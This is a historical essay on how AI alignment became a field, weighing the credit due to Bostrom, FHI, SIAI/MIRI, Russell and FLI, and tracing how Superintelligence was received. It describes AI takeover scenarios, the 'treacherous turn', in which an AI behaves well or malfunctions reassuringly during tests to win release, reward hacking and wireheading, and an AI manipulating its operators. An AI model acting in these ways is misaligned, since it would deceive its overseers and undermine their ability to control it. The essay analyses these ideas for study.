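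1. People may well create a superintelligence this century. There are several routes, including programming one directly and copying a human brain in software, so failure on one route would not rule it out.
2. Intelligent systems can help design better ones, so progress could speed up sharply once machines are about as capable as people.
3. The first superintelligence could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and could bring all the resources on Earth under its control. Bostrom calls this lead a "decisive strategic advantage".
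4. Its intelligence would not guarantee that it had goals people would approve of (the orthogonality thesis).
5. Whatever its goals, it would probably want as many resources as it could get (the instrumental convergence thesis).
6. Human bodies are made of useful atoms, and people need many other resources to survive.

If all of this is true, the first superintelligence could have the power and a reason to do things that wipe out humanity. Bostrom calls this a plausible default outcome, meaning it may well happen unless somebody works to prevent it.

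In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers two ways to prevent a catastrophe: limiting what the machine can do and shaping its goals. He argues that limits are unreliable, because a superintelligence would probably find ways of affecting the world that its keepers had missed, so people would have to shape its goals. A reader who accepts this argument has to accept that somebody should work on alignment, and this may be the book's most important step for the history of the field.

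*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract, describes how sensible people could go wrong even if they tested a machine in a closed environment and released it only if it behaved well. In his story, driverless cars crash less often and military robots kill fewer bystanders as AI improves. Everyone learns from solid data that smarter machines are safer. People who predicted disaster have been wrong repeatedly, and large industries depend on further progress. Researchers then test a much more general AI, which behaves better the more intelligent it gets, and they let it out.

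A dangerous machine able to plan would also behave well in the tests, since it needs people to release it. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". He adds that a machine might not even need to survive the tests. If it expected its programmers to build a successor with similar goals, it might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that they would shut it down, think they had learned something and trust the next version more.

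A treacherous turn can begin without a plan to deceive anyone. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, which delights the sponsor. Then the AI becomes intelligent enough to realize that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work better.

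The treacherous turn is a good answer to anyone who thinks testing can settle whether a machine is safe. If safe and dangerous machines would both pass the tests, we learn little from a pass. But one could make the same argument against any system that has behaved well so far, and Bostrom does not say in the passage how much a long record of good behavior should reassure us. Presumably it should count for something, particularly with machines too weak to plan a deception.

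Some of the premises also depend on each other. The case for unlimited resource-gathering is clearest for a machine without rivals. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom wrote that competition between superintelligences would complicate the reasons for it in ways that nobody fully understood. If several comparable systems appeared at about the same time, the third premise would fail and the fifth would become less certain. The fourth premise is only that dangerous goals are possible. To argue that they are likely, Bostrom adds that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would probably be easier to build than one that shares human values. This is a guess about engineering that the philosophical argument does not support.

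These weaknesses are only a minor objection to crediting Bostrom. A book can win attention for a problem without proving its case, as long as outsiders can follow the argument and see where they disagree. Brundage (2015), reviewing *Superintelligence* in *Futures*, wrote that earlier discussion of long-term AI risk had mostly been confined to conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. He found Bostrom's book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of them. Brundage later led a report that came out of an FHI workshop, but he was at Arizona State University when he wrote the review.

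### What the Oxford name was worth

Supporters of this view think Bostrom's academic position mattered as well as his argument. Yudkowsky had left high school to teach himself and had no university post. Around 2011 he and Bostrom wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge University Press handbook. Ough writes that working with Bostrom "symbolised the entrance" of Yudkowsky's ideas into academia.

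Yet the academics closest to FHI seem to have been among the least impressed by it. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough quotes an Oxford academic from another department as saying that the university's philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, explained that the philosophers valued frequently cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

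FHI therefore had Oxford's name but little support from Oxford's philosophers. The name may have been enough for outsiders. A software executive or civil servant deciding whether to spend an evening on a strange book would see the university's name on the cover and not know what its faculty thought. This is a plausible inference, but only readers' own testimony could confirm it.

The evidence is more direct for governments. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015, and Sandberg names eight FHI researchers whom the UK parliament invited to speak, although some of them worked on biological risks. These invitations show that officials regarded FHI as a respectable source of advice, though not that it changed policy. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up an AI governance program at FHI. The program became the institute's largest team and left the university in 2021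 as an independent center.

Working AI researchers were harder to win over. Sandberg recalls that many doubted whether AI safety contained any real science, and that FHI's staff responded by publishing at AI conferences. In 2011, FHI also began asking experts in surveys when they expected machines to match human abilities. A survey that Katja Grace led in 2017 found that AI researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades and saw a non-trivial chance of extremely bad results, such as human extinction. Findings like these made it harder to dismiss the worry as something only philosophers and bloggers believed.

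### The ten-year gap

Defenders of SIAI can object that FHI came late to AI. Sandberg himself writes that AI "wasn't yet a core part" of FHI's academic research before about 2010. By then SIAI was ten years old, and Yudkowsky had finished the essays that drew many of its recruits.

Sandberg replies that FHI's members had been discussing the danger for many years and that AI was among the risks that worried them most. Bostrom's early papers support this, as does FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, which had AI on the program and Yudkowsky as a speaker. But discussions inside an institute with three salaried researchers and a director could not reach many people, so they show that FHI cared about the problem but not that it got others to care.

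A better reply is that FHI spent its first years building the academic standing it needed to publish something as odd as *Superintelligence* under the university's name. Between November 2005 and July 2007, it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Many were on enhancement or on topics that its grants required. Its appointment panels included outside members of the faculty, so it also had to hire people whose work made sense to conventional academics. This argument is probably partly right, although nobody has shown that readers of the book knew or cared about the earlier papers. Bostrom might have had much the same reception if he had been an Oxford philosopher without an institute.

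The delay may also have helped by accident. As Ough notes, AI research was coming out of a long slump in the early 2010s, just as FHI turned to the subject. A book making the same arguments from Oxford in 2004 would have reached readers who had seen little progress in AI for years.

The gap weakens any claim that FHI originated the field more than it weakens the claim that FHI made the subject respectable, since the idea had to exist before anyone could make it respectable. But Sandberg's wording limits the second claim too, because if FHI formalized discussions already taking place in an AI safety community, other people had built at least part of that community first.

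## The case that the credit is shared or belongs to others

People at SIAI and FHI mostly behaved like colleagues, though the two previous cases treat the institutes as rivals. They thanked and cited each other, wrote papers together and argued on the same websites, so it may make little sense to divide the credit between them. Another view is that both institutes get too much credit. Earlier scientists had already stated the problem, more influential ones later got people to listen, and after 2012 AI improved so fast that somebody would probably have raised it anyway.

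### Where the ideas in *Superintelligence* came from

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), the book that made the subject respectable, contains a good deal of other people's thinking, which supports the case for shared credit. Bostrom was fairly open about this in the acknowledgments, where he thanked 60 people for discussions, among them Yudkowsky, Hanson, Russell, Tegmark and Hassabis, and warned that the influences were "too many to fully document". The table traces six of the book's main ideas to earlier versions.

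| Idea | Earlier versions | Credit in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1959 and 1965 | Bostrom quotes Good's 1965 passage in the first chapter |
| Orthogonality | Hume, 1739 (a related view about people); Yudkowsky, 2006 and 2009; Bostrom, 2012, who named it | Bostrom cites his own 2012 paper and Armstrong's of 2013, and discusses Hume |
| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro, 2007 and 2008; Bostrom, 2012, who named it | Bostrom calls Omohundro's papers "pioneering" |
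| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky, 2004 | A section of about six pages, under Yudkowsky's name for the idea |
| Oracle AI | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012 | No source for the term in the notes to the chapter on oracles |
| Treacherous turn | A novel by Thomas J. Ryan, 1977; Yudkowsky, 2008 (a related warning) | Bostrom cites Yudkowsky for the related warning |

Neither institute originated the idea of an intelligence explosion, the runaway progress that I. J. Good expected once machines could design better machines. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wrote in 1965 that the first machine far more intelligent than people would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Bostrom thinks Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of this scenario.

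The idea of instrumental convergence also began outside both institutes. Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would develop "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless deliberately counteracted. As Burden et al. list them, these drives already include most of Bostrom's five intermediate goals, and his clearest addition is better technology. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom agreed that the underlying idea was the same but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. For example, filing a tax return helps people pursue almost any goal by keeping them out of trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

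SIAI took up Omohundro's idea before Bostrom named it. In 2010 it published a paper by Carl Shulman on what the drives meant for catastrophic risk, which is listed in *Basic AI drive*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online reference work. Bostrom cited the paper two years later. So Omohundro, an outside computer scientist, had the idea, Shulman applied it to catastrophes in a paper for SIAI, and Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave it the name and the list of exceptions that people now use.

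Orthogonality is harder to trace, partly because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were arguing about it before either institute existed. In an email discussion in 1998, Yudkowsky maintained that if something was objectively moral, superintelligent beings would reliably recognize it and act on it. Bostrom doubted this. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and that even a mind that could tell right from wrong might not be motivated to do right. That position, which Yudkowsky then opposed, is close to the thesis Bostrom published 14 years later.

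But in the same discussion Yudkowsky saw a danger that Bostrom played down. Bostrom had suggested giving weight to the survival of people already alive. Yudkowsky asked whether Bostrom knew all the logical consequences of that, and whether he could define "human". He warned that an overly rigid definition might keep people alive for trillions of years while forbidding them any relief from boredom. Bostrom thought this unlikely and proposed safeguards, such as letting humans overrule the other rules by democratic vote. He also said he hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence.

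Each of them therefore had roughly half of the later argument. Bostrom saw that intelligence would not guarantee good goals, and Yudkowsky saw that a good-sounding goal can have terrible results when a powerful system follows it literally. By the time of *Superintelligence*, both men accepted both points. One old email thread can't show who taught whom, but it fits joint credit better than it fits either rival account.

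Coherent extrapolated volition is the idea in the table that most clearly belongs to one person. Yudkowsky proposed and named it in 2004, but Bostrom traces part of the thinking back to Good, who suggested in 1982 that people might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve the problems of philosophy, including ethics. Good's version leaves open what would motivate the machine before it found the answer, which is the problem Yudkowsky was trying to solve. Bostrom uses the general term "indirect normativity" for having a machine work out the right values when nobody can write them down.

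An early version of the treacherous turn appears in Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, in which a self-improving computer worm learns to fake its own death so it can gain power in secret. Bostrom's note to Yudkowsky covers only the narrower point that a method of control might appear to work in one setting and fail catastrophically when the setting changes. He attaches it to the example of the AI that pleases its sponsor until it discovers electrodes, and that AI need not have been deceiving anyone at the start.

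The fuller analysis of deliberate deception seems to be mostly Bostrom's. He observes, for instance, that a deceptive AI would be vulnerable at one moment, when it first realizes that it ought to hide its thoughts, because it would not yet have hidden that realization. He calls this moment the "conception of deception" and recommends monitoring the AI continuously and keeping a complete record of its activity, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that nobody can rewrite.

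Bostrom's notes also point to smaller contributions from other people. He attributes the story of the AI that destroys the solar system to settle the Riemann hypothesis to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, which may explain why Yudkowsky could have an imagined skeptic tell it in 2001. The word "wireheading", for an AI that seizes control of its own reward signal, seems to come from the science-fiction writer Larry Niven. In the chapter on oracles and "tool-AIs", Bostrom cites the 2012 essay in which Karnofsky criticized SIAI and declined to recommend it to donors.

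In 2015, one LessWrong commenter rejected the idea that the book owed most of its content to Yudkowsky. He said that Bostrom had thought of Friendly AI first, and that Bostrom and Armstrong had done more work on orthogonality. He also said that Bostrom and Hanson had supplied most of the material on worlds with many competing AIs, and that Sandberg and Yudkowsky had both helped distinguish oracles from other kinds of system. He accepted that many of the book's ideas were causally connected to Yudkowsky, but thought Bostrom had contributed more of its value. Another reader replied that Bostrom might have noticed the problem first, but that Yudkowsky had done more work on it and published earlier.

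The notes support much of the comment. Bostrom cites himself and Armstrong on orthogonality, and he cites Hanson several times in the chapter on competing AIs. The claim about Friendly AI is more doubtful. Bostrom did raise the question of a superintelligence's motives in print in 1998, but only in a short passage, and the emails from that year show that he underrated a large part of the difficulty, so the reply is also fair. The commenter also omits Shulman, whom Bostrom thanks for a specific idea about controlling an AI and cites in at least four chapters.

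All six ideas predate 2014, though Bostrom himself had named three of them. But counting earlier ideas is a poor measure of the work it took to combine them. Readers of Good, Omohundro and Yudkowsky could have assembled the argument on their own, but hardly anyone outside a small circle had.

### How the two institutes overlapped

FHI helped create LessWrong, SIAI's best recruiting ground. In November 2006 it started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality and the future. The main writers were Yudkowsky and Hanson, an FHI research associate, and many of the essays in the Sequences first appeared there. Yudkowsky moved much of this writing to LessWrong when he opened it in 2009, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Sandberg describes Overcoming Bias as "a seed" for LessWrong.

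This weakens the case for crediting SIAI alone with LessWrong's recruits. But it does not show that FHI made LessWrong possible, because Yudkowsky already had his mailing lists and his plan to recruit by writing about rationality. Without the Oxford blog, he would probably have found another outlet, though perhaps with fewer readers and no economist to argue with.

Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson illustrates the overlap, since it took place on a blog that FHI had founded. They debated the question again, this time in person, at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. When MIRI published the whole exchange, it gave the two men equal billing, although Hanson rejected a central part of MIRI's case.

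The two institutes helped each other. Bostrom brought Yudkowsky's work to an academic press, and FHI gave Yudkowsky a place on its 2008 conference program. FHI, in turn, used LessWrong to explain itself to donors. In a LessWrong comment that Sandberg quotes, a member of FHI worried that private donors would hold against it the less relevant work it had to do for academic grants.

Some people belonged to both circles for years. Shulman, one of the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, later published a paper with Bostrom in 2012. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, was one of 11 people whom Bostrom thanked for especially detailed comments on *Superintelligence*. Malo Bourgon, now MIRI's chief executive, helped prepare the manuscript. Armstrong, from the Oxford side, later worked with MIRI's researchers on their paper about corrigibility.

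MIRI treated Bostrom's *Superintelligence* almost as its own book. It wrote a reading guide, and members of LessWrong read the book together in weekly parts for months. Yudkowsky et al., in the online alignment guide page *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, call it the original book-form introduction to the basics of the subject. Opponents also grouped Bostrom with Yudkowsky. Goertzel (2015), for example, answered Bostrom's book and a collection of Yudkowsky's essays in a single article, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*.

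This is strong evidence that the groups influenced each other from at least 2006. It is weaker evidence that they deserve equal credit, since close collaborators can contribute very different amounts. Each group also made a contribution that the other could not have made. SIAI published its long study of Friendly AI in 2001, before FHI existed, and the book had an Oxford professor as its author, which SIAI could not have provided. The case for joint credit is strongest for 2006 to 2014, when it is hard to describe either group's achievements without mentioning someone from the other.

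### Wiener, Good and the novelists

The idea behind AI alignment dates from well before 2000, which matters if credit goes to whoever had it first. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described the problem in terms that still apply almost unchanged. If a machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that people cannot step in before it has finished, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Bostrom quotes the passage in a note, as an exception to his complaint that the pioneers of AI gave almost no thought to risk.

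Good went further in 1970 and explained why keeping a hand on the power switch, as some people had suggested, might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators and see that they were well paid. It could pick older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. He also called for an association to study the implications, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

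Novelists had also reached parts of the argument. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots follow a kind instruction, to serve people and guard them from harm, by interfering in everything and lobotomizing anyone who resists. Wilks (2019), a professor lecturing at Gresham College in London, argued that science fiction was one of the motives for the revival of the idea in Bostrom's book. He may be right about where people get the idea, but a familiar story can also make a danger easier to dismiss. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both worked hard to persuade readers that a dangerous AI need not resemble the robots in films.

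Wiener and Good have a very good claim to originating the cause, and the later institutes never hid their debt to them. But they have a poor claim to getting it recognized. Good's association had not appeared by 1980, and no research field grew up around Wiener's warning. Minsky and the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, whom AI researchers could hardly have dismissed as amateurs, also voiced worries about superintelligent machines in the 1970s and 1980s. Alignment still did not become a field in those decades, so stating the problem was not enough.

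### Russell and Tegmark

Stuart Russell has the best claim of anyone outside both institutes to have made AI alignment respectable among computer scientists. He is a professor at Berkeley, and many researchers learned AI from his textbook. When he said that the standard way of building AI was dangerous, colleagues who disagreed could not dismiss him as ignorant of the field.

Russell had also long been asking what would happen if AI succeeded. The first edition of the textbook, in 1995, included a section on the question, though he recalls in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that the section reached no firm conclusions. By the third edition, around 2010, people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but they were mostly outsiders. By 2013 he was convinced that the question belonged in mainstream AI research and might be the most important one facing humanity.

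If Russell remembers the date correctly, *Superintelligence* cannot have converted him, since it came out a year later. But he may not have reached his view independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The textbook he wrote with Norvig had cited Yudkowsky since 2009, although Norvig may have written that passage. Russell gave the keynote at FHI's conference in September 2013, and Bostrom thanked him for discussions while writing the book. At most, we can say that Russell knew the outsiders' arguments and judged them for himself. He has also often quoted Wiener's sentence about purposes, so his version of the problem has a source outside both institutes.

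Max Tegmark, a physicist, and the other founders of FLI contributed in a different way, by bringing people together and finding money for them. FHI had held its own AI conferences, but it was a guest at FLI's conferences in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar. FLI had no position of its own to defend, which may have made it a more acceptable host for AI researchers than MIRI, whose manner had put many of them off.

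FLI's founders did not come to the subject on their own, though. Tallinn named MIRI as a key source of his views. Tegmark wrote a paper with Bostrom in 2005 on estimating the maximum rate of planet-destroying catastrophes. The paper was not about AI, but it appeared before the first Singularity Summit, the event series that some people credit with drawing Tegmark in, so both institutes have a claim to an early connection with him. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which began in 2012, also had a link to FHI, whose former administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the centre's founding executive director.

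Russell and FLI deserve a large part of the credit for making AI alignment legitimate, particularly among scientists. Their role supports the view that credit is widely shared more than the view that SIAI and FHI hardly mattered, because most of the people involved had been talking to one or both of those organizations.

### Would progress in AI have been enough?

The most radical objection is that no one in particular deserves the credit. Around 2012, faster hardware allowed researchers to train much larger neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples through many layers of simple connected units. This approach, called deep learning, soon produced systems that recognized images, played Atari games as well as people and beat a champion at Go. Burden et al. report that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then about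 every 5.7 months until around 2015. At the new pace, it would grow about 80-fold in three years, compared with about threefold at the old pace.

On this view, progress in AI drew attention to warnings that had not changed. SIAI had published its main arguments by 2009 but remained tiny. Then AI began to work, and within a few years the same arguments had large funders. A sensible person who watched a program teach itself to play games might wonder where AI was heading, even if they had never heard of Bostrom.

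*Superintelligence* appeared two years after the deep learning breakthrough and a few months before the first large grants, so the timing alone cannot show whether the book or the breakthrough drew the funding. Burden et al. write that attention from the book and progress in deep learning together served as a rallying cry for talent and funding, and they say only that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the growth that followed.

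A better test is what people worried about when AI improved and they had not encountered Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's arguments. After a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956, its pioneers expected machines to match people within a generation or so but, as Bostrom observes, barely considered what would happen after that. Another boom came in the early 1980s, when Japan put large sums into AI and several other countries followed. Neither boom led to a field of alignment research. This is weak evidence, though, because the programs of the time were so limited that researchers had little reason to fear them.

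Rapid progress in AI could lead able people to worry about employment, even in a program connected to FHI. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who worked in the Oxford Martin School program on future technology that supported FHI, asked which jobs recent progress in AI could automate. Their estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk became one of the most cited findings in the debate about AI. Others have worried about autonomous weapons, accidents with driverless cars or unfair decisions. All of these are reasonable responses to capable AI, and none requires asking what goals a machine smarter than its makers would have.

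The British astronomer Martin Rees, who had far more scientific standing than Yudkowsky or Bostrom, warned in *Our Final Century* that humanity might not survive the next hundred years. But he didn't single out AI, and he placed the best-known advocates of the idea of runaway machine intelligence at or beyond the "visionary fringe". He wrote before deep learning and might have judged differently ten years later.

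Part of the alignment problem turns up in ordinary engineering. Anyone who trains a program by rewarding it soon finds that it can earn the reward in ways nobody wanted. One circuit, for example, did so by picking up radio signals from nearby computers. Wiener worked out the general point from the machines of 1960, without help from any institute. With thousands more people training much stronger systems after 2012, some of them would surely have rediscovered it and studied it. Deep learning also changed how people did the research. Burden et al. describe the work before 2014 as largely theoretical, and say that experiments became common once researchers could see what advanced AI might look like.

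It is less clear that engineers would have studied deception during testing, or resistance to shutdown, before their systems were capable of either. A program that cheats at a game gives its designer a reason to fix the reward, but not to suspect that a later program will behave well only while she is watching. Experience might even suggest that smarter systems are safer, as with the driverless cars in Bostrom's story. Anyone worried about these problems in 2014 had to reason about machines that did not yet exist, and nearly everyone doing that in detail had some connection with SIAI or FHI.

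Progress in AI probably explains most of the field's size and much of its timing. Without the earlier arguments, researchers would probably still have worked on making AI systems do what their designers intend, but they would have started later, and the work would have looked more like quality control.

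## How Superintelligence was received, 2014 to 2015

Praise for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does not by itself show that the book changed anyone's mind, because people also recommend books they already agree with. Its admirers often cite the famous people who praised it or repeated its warning, above all Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking. To credit the book with winning someone over, we would need to know that he was not worried before reading it and that he afterwards did something he would not have done anyway. None of the three clearly meets both conditions, and two had said they were worried before the book came out.

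### Who was worried already

In April 2014, about three months before *Superintelligence* was published in Britain, Stephen Hawking wrote a newspaper article on the danger of superhuman AI with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. A blogger, Wei, had quoted it by 22 April in *We should take Skynet seriously*, and The Independent published its version, *Stephen Hawking*, in Britain on 1 May. The four scientists used a new Johnny Depp film about a superintelligent machine to introduce the subject. They argued that nothing in physics prevents a machine from out-thinking a human brain, and that such a machine could keep improving its own design. If aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, the scientists wrote, humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, but that was more or less how it was treating AI.

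They credited the idea of self-improving machines to I. J. Good and mentioned neither Bostrom nor his forthcoming book. They said that little serious research on the problem took place outside four nonprofit institutes, which they named as FHI, MIRI, FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to Moss (2014), a notice from Cambridge's philosophy faculty, Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were already on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. The book therefore cannot have persuaded any of them to take the problem seriously, though people around Bostrom may have influenced them earlier.

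Musk's interest predates the book. Benzinga, relaying a 2023 *New York Times* story, reports that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told him in 2012 that Musk's plan to settle Mars would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow the settlers there. Musk was speechless, and invested in DeepMind soon afterwards. This account is secondhand, but Musk gave a similar motive on CNBC on 17 June 2014. Weiss (2014) reported in *Elon Musk* that he said he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, to keep an eye on the field and not to make a profit. He also talked about *The Terminator*. Google had bought DeepMind that January, so Musk had invested at least six months before the book appeared. Hassabis had spoken at FHI's 2011 conference, where Bostrom's early manuscript circulated, so FHI may have influenced Musk indirectly, but this is a guess.

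### The endorsements

On 3 August 2014, Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). In a second tweet that day, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that Musk had read the book, which was due out in the United States about a month later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* notes that he also recommended *Our Final Invention* by James Barrat.

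The book became a bestseller that year, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom. He does not say when it reached the list, so we can't tell how many of the sales were due to Musk. I think Musk probably did more to make the book famous than it did to shape his opinions.

In October 2014, Musk told students at MIT that AI was probably the biggest threat to human existence, that it might need regulatory oversight, and that building it was like "summoning the demon". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported the talk and added that he had joined its advisory board several months earlier. In January 2015 he gave FLI $10 million for research. Superintelligence was published between his first investments in AI companies and his first large gift for safety, and it may have helped move him from watching the field to paying for research.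 But his contact with the Cambridge centre and FLI could have had the same effect.

Gates is a more plausible convert, since he had no visible tie to any of these groups. On 29 March 2015 he appeared with Musk at the Boao Forum, a business conference in China, in a conversation led by Robin Li, the head of the Chinese internet company Baidu. *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015) reported the same day that Gates had brought up the book, and the Future of Humanity Institute quoted him as saying he would "highly recommend" it. *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (Tegmark, 2015) adds that Gates shared Musk's concerns, wondered how anyone could fail to see the "huge challenge", and called FLI's new research program "absolutely fantastic". None of these reports says when he began to worry, or that he did anything about it afterwards. He spoke eight months after Musk's tweet, and by then he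 could have heard the warning from many people.

| Person | Worried before the book? | Response to the book | What he did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Yes, by June 2014 at the latest | Recommended it in August 2014 | Spoke in Puerto Rico and gave FLI $10 million |
| Hawking | Yes, by April 2014 | Repeated its warning, according to the *New Yorker* | Signed the open letter of January 2015 |
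| Gates | Unclear | Recommended it in March 2015 | Praised FLI's program |
| Russell | Yes, by 2013 | Supported Bostrom publicly | Helped organize the Puerto Rico conference and write its research agenda |

The people who did most for AI alignment afterwards were already worried, but the book gave them a long argument by an Oxford philosopher to point to. Musk's tweet named the book as well as giving a warning, so Pasick and Newcomb could both tell their readers about it. Khatchadourian also reports that the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered the book important. Parfit taught at Oxford, so at least one eminent philosopher there took Bostrom seriously.

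### What AI researchers objected to

Khatchadourian observed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Most of those he quoted thought Bostrom was worrying much too early. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called it ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Another leading researcher, whom Khatchadourian does not name, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars.

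Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", but his position was milder than that phrase suggests. He agreed that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions, and had written a short paper on them decades before, but had concluded that they were too remote to think about productively. He said that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, and he wanted to see evidence. That forecast now looks poor, although it was ordinary for a computer scientist in 2015.

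Russell replied with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good answer to anyone who is certain that AI is eons away, but a weaker argument for starting work at once, because many expected breakthroughs never came.

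Bostrom went further in his reply, saying that it might take longer to learn how to control a superintelligence than to build one, and that there might be little warning. Researchers could work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot. But the step from there to a genius might be very short, because the brains of a village idiot and a genius are almost identical. If he was right, anyone who waited for Etzioni's evidence would start work on control too late. The similarity between human brains does not prove that the last step would be short for a machine, but it shows why slow progress is not a good reason to feel safe.

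Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, objected to having the debate at all. He said that it was really about religion, and that people were dramatizing their beliefs with a story about the end of days. Bostrom was open to this charge because he wore an ankle band with contact details for the company that was to freeze his body after he died. But Lanier's complaint is about the motives of the people making the argument, and does not refute the argument.

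Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, disagreed with Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015. He told Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070 and that political systems would use it to terrorize people. When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He admitted that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Bostrom complained at the meeting that some people thought the problem was hopeless and others thought it would solve itself, so neither group saw a reason to try.

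### The Puerto Rico conference

Six months after the book appeared, FLI brought some of these people together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. *The Future of AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists the participants, who included DeepMind's three founders, Google's general counsel, and Tom Dietterich, president of the AAAI, the main professional association for AI researchers. Bostrom and several FHI colleagues were also there, as were Yudkowsky, Soares and Muehlhauser from MIRI. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that these people were not usually in the same room, and that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights.

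The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took care to make AI researchers comfortable at its Puerto Rico conference. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), nine of the eleven members of the scientific organizing committee came from AI research or AI companies, and none came from FHI or MIRI. There were no journalists, and nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission. The program began with law, economics and the prospects for human-level AI, and left the question of what such machines might do until the second afternoon. Bostrom, Musk and Jaan Tallinn then spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky sat on the discussion panel. Participants also had more than two hours on each of the two full days to talk on the beach.

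Tegmark said that people were ready to listen to each other by the time Bostrom's session started. He hosted the meeting, so he was hardly neutral, and its confidentiality rule makes his account hard to check. But the meeting let critics question Bostrom and Yudkowsky in person and gave both sides a reason to look for something they could all sign, neither of which the book alone could do. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) lists the reception of *Superintelligence* and reports from Puerto Rico among his reasons for taking the risk more seriously.

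### A letter that almost anyone could sign

FLI released an open letter on 11 January with more than 70 signatures, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention superintelligence, extinction, Bostrom or MIRI. The signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include the prominent AI researchers Etzioni, Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. None of these four is on the list of participants in Puerto Rico, so the letter reached well beyond the people who had been there. More than 8,000 people had signed by October.

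Etzioni signed the letter even though he dismissed the fear of intelligent machines as a Frankenstein complex, so signing it clearly did not mean endorsing *Superintelligence*. The press was less careful about what signing meant. One report, reproduced in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, described the letter as a pledge to keep AI from growing beyond humanity's control.

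Bostrom's and MIRI's ideas do appear in the research agenda attached to the letter, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published under the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The first part covers unemployment, the liability of driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and software that does not behave as intended. One example, a small and plausible version of the paperclip problem, is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as much dirt as possible, and so repeatedly empties its container and cleans up the same dirt.

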